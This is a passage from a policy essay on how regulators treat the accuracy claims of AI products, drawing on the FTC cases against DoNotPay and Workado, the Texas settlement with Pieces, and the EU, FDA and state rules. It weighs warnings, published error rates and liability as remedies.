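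DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one time for $36 every two months. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.* (2025), the company promised "ironclad" demand letters and quoted The Los Angeles Times as calling the service astonishingly similar to a human lawyer. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers.

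A DoNotPay user who wanted to sue for assault entered a short phrase describing the incident and got back only half a page, containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. The company had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and it had not hired lawyers to check them. In January 2022 it promised California's state bar that it would stop using the "robot lawyer" slogan, but kept using it.

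The FTC (2025) made DoNotPay pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming, without sufficient evidence, that it performs like a lawyer. The company settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The payment equals about 900 annual subscriptions at $216 each. The case established that DoNotPay lacked evidence for its claims, but the complaint gives no error rate for its legal documents.

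### Workado's 98.3%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) traces the figure to an undergraduate thesis. Students in Norway had trained a model to tell human research abstracts from ones written by ChatGPT, then released it publicly. Workado built its product on that model and reused its accuracy score on academic text, although Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary writing. Workado did not test the tool on such text itself.

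The students had tested the model and published the results. On non-academic text, its best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. When the FTC announced the case, it said the tool's accuracy on general content was "just 53 percent", confusing the share of AI-written text caught with overall accuracy. That mistake is good evidence that accuracy is hard to sum up in one number. If half of the test texts were human and both results came from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, because the average of 96 and 53 is 74.5. Calling every text human would have been right half the time, so the tool had a skill of 1 − 25.5/50, or about 0.49, which means it made about half as many errors as that baseline. Its accuracy was still far below the claimed 98.3%.

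The FTC's final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. The agency's summary of the order lists no payment. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards for "competent and reliable" evidence are still developing.

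### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 hallucination

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General (2024) announced that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data.

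The announcement contains no corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure, Healthcare Dive reported. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but they can work out how much evidence the claim needed. If the rate was per summary, then to be 95% confident that it was below one in 100,000, reviewers would have had to check

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.00001)} \approx 300{,}000$$

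summaries without finding a single severe hallucination. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. Pieces had plenty of material, since it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It also complained, with some justice, that the industry had no agreed way to classify hallucinations by risk. But a company that defines "severe" itself can make the rate as low as it likes.

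Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes, but Pieces paid nothing. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that for five years, the settlement requires Pieces to define any measure of its AI's output that it advertises and describe how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor confirm the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that Texas can end the agreement after one year if the company asks.

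### Later cases and one reversal

In December 2025 the FTC set aside one of its AI orders, a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce customer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review past orders that might burden innovation. The reversal has little bearing on accuracy claims, because Rytr's alleged offence was selling a tool that customers might use to deceive others. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found no allegation that anyone had published a false review. In the same order, the FTC promises to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cites DoNotPay as an example.

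In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The total is nearly five times what DoNotPay paid, but still small for a large media company.

The FTC has also proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 31 July. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the policy would treat a company as deceptive if it deliberately steered a model away from the correct answer without telling users. Errors that come from a model's technical limits would not by themselves count as deception, so the policy is less relevant to false answers than it sounds. The FTC (2026) is mainly concerned about ideological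 steering, and about a Colorado law that it believes could require such steering.

Read literally, the proposal might also cover a company that knew its chatbot should decline more questions but had it guess because users like answers. The company would have deliberately chosen another objective over accuracy. But none of the FTC's examples suggests that it has such a case in mind, and proving the choice would require internal documents.

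The proposal's treatment of disclaimers could matter more. Companies that pursue a goal other than accuracy would have to tell users this prominently, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough. By the same logic, a seller that advertises reliable answers could not rely on a small-print warning that the answers may be wrong.

Groups that usually disagree have objected to the FTC's proposal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The free-market R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), welcomes the proposal's attack on state laws but objects to federal policing of algorithms' output. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a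 Factory Setting* (2026) that the agency misunderstands what accuracy means for an AI system. These objections are strong where the truth is politically contested, but weaker against a rule that a company advertising 98.3% accuracy must have measured it, because the company chose the number and the regulator only has to ask where it came from.

### Duties to publish accuracy

All the American cases began with a claim a company chose to advertise. The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires their providers to state the level of accuracy and the measure used in the instructions for use, whether or not they advertise it. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, but not necessarily to the patient or litigant it affects. The Act leaves the choice of measure largely open and has the Commission encourage the development of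 benchmarks.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing it in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. These are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that older safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Few products that people use for everyday answers would fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act's list includes systems that triage emergency patients and systems that help judges research the law, but not research tools for lawyers. A health chatbot's position depends largely on what its provider says it is for, so a company that disclaims diagnosis and triage has a good chance of avoiding those rules even if users ask about little else.

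The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relies on intended use in a similar way. In January 2026 it issued revised guidance on two kinds of health software. One document covers low-risk "general wellness" products, including many wearable devices. The other covers software that advises health professionals, which is exempt from device regulation if the professional can review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA relaxed this policy to let such software offer a single recommendation, instead of a list, when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption doesn't extend to software for patients, so a chatbot sold to diagnose heart attacks would still need the FDA's attention. But Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the guidance, said the agency did not intend to regulate software that simply provides information. OpenAI and Microsoft describe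 their health products in roughly those terms.

State laws mostly concern who or what is giving the advice. Since 2025, California has required clinics to tell patients when AI wrote a clinical message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Since January 2026, it has also barred AI products from implying that a licensed professional is behind their advice. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Illinois prohibits companies from offering therapy by AI alone, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. None of these laws requires companies to disclose an error rate. For legal chatbots, states have relied mainly on older rules that reserve the practice of law for lawyers. California's bar sent DoNotPay a cease-and-desist notice under such rules in 2023.

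| Rule | Products it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **US ban on deceptive claims** | Any of them, if the seller makes a factual claim without evidence | Wrong answers from sellers who promise nothing specific |
| **EU accuracy declaration** | Emergency triage systems, many medical devices, research tools for judges | Weather apps, search summaries, general chatbots, research tools for lawyers |
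| **FDA device rules** | Software sold to diagnose or treat | Chatbots that only "provide information", and everything outside health |
| **State chatbot laws** | AI therapists, AI posing as clinicians, clinics' AI messages | The accuracy of the answers, along with weather, search and legal research |

The ban on deceptive claims has the widest reach of these rules, but regulators have used it narrowly, against small companies such as DoNotPay, Workado and Pieces. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and AccuWeather's founder said its 90-day forecast beat historical averages. Both are factual claims of the kind Section 5 covers, and the FTC could ask either company for its evidence without deciding what is true about law or the weather.

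### Warnings

Warnings are the easiest remedy to adopt, and a company could almost immediately restore the medical disclaimers its chatbots used to give. But a warning on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry a warning, an answer with a warning is 10% likely to be wrong, the same as the average. If the system instead warns on 20 answers that include 8 of the wrong ones, the chance of error is 40% for an answer with a warning and only 2.5% for one without, so users can decide which answers to check.

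A legal duty to warn pushes companies towards useless general warnings, because they can be penalized for leaving a warning out but not for adding one. Useful warnings mark the specific answers that are likely to be wrong, which requires a system that can identify them. The Climate Prediction Center's forecasters can apply their "equal chances" label because they know when they can't make a reliable prediction, but the health chatbots' confidence ratings were hardly better than random. Until chatbots can identify their likely errors, general warnings will protect companies from complaints more than they protect users from errors.

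### Published accuracy figures

An error rate for a named task would help buyers more, particularly hospitals and law firms, which choose between products deliberately. Measuring one need not be expensive. A company can estimate an error rate of around 10% to within two percentage points by grading about 860 answers, or 8,600 for separate figures on ten subjects. Only claims about very rare errors, like the one Pieces made, require grading hundreds of thousands of answers.

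The most serious objection is that companies will improve their published accuracy figures instead of their products. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse as a result. An AI company could similarly have its product decline the hardest questions, or train it on material that resembles the test. Declining hard questions may be what a good system should do, so a published error rate is informative only alongside the share of questions declined. Training on material that resembles the test is harder to prevent, and calls for an outside tester who writes new questions and keeps them private.

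It is also uncertain whether published scores make products safer. The standard example of success was Los Angeles, where restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the case in 2019 with better data and found that the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, and illness then fell just as much in neighbouring counties without them. Accuracy figures would still help careful buyers choose, but they may do little for people who never look at them.

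### Liability for errors

Liability has the best experimental support, since it was the condition that kept sellers honest in Dulleck and colleagues' credence-goods market. But the experimenters enforced it perfectly by making it impossible for sellers to supply insufficient quality. A real patient has to discover that the chatbot was wrong and prove that its answer caused the harm, which is hard when the illness might have run the same course anyway.

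The strongest objection to full liability is that it can drive out products that help users on balance. Suppose a free health chatbot saves each of 95 people $100 and costs each of 5 people $1,000. Users as a group gain $9,500 − $5,000 = $4,500. If the company earns $20 per user from advertising, it takes in $2,000 and owes $5,000 in damages, so it withdraws the product and users lose the benefit. Full liability works well only if the company earns enough from the benefits it provides to pay for the harm it causes. A subscription service for law firms might, but a free service for people who can't afford a doctor probably would not. A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it skipped reasonable testing or ignored known failures, would reduce the problem, but courts would have to decide how much testing is reasonable.

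The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive sets a stricter rule for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it offers little to someone who lost a case because of a false citation. It also excludes information itself, such as the content of an e-book, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a software defect or just incorrect information.

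### Teaching companies to claim nothing

A drawback of penalising false claims is that a company can avoid any risk by publishing no figures. A company that never tested anything is then safer than a competitor that tested carelessly and advertised the result. Even the Pieces agreement has this gap, because it requires the company to explain its measures only when it advertises them. Companies can still promise reliability in terms that nobody can measure, as Thomson Reuters currently does by describing its legal tool as "Fiduciary-Grade AI".

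The penalties so far are probably too small to deter companies that profit from bold claims. If a company has a 10% chance of a penalty like DoNotPay's $193,000, the expected cost is $19,300, and any claim that brings in more than that is profitable on average. Much larger fines would deter false figures, but they would also discourage honest companies with good but imperfect evidence from publishing their results. Regulators could limit this by protecting any company that publishes its method and reports its results accurately, even if a later test finds a higher error rate.

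A more direct rule would require companies to disclose an accuracy figure, so that they can't avoid penalties by saying nothing, and would penalise them only for misreporting it. The EU's rule for high-risk systems should work roughly this way once it applies. Extending the rule to every chatbot would be hard to justify, since nobody could define the task to be measured. It would be easier to justify for products sold for one purpose, such as legal research or summarising hospital records, because the buyers already know which errors they are afraid of.
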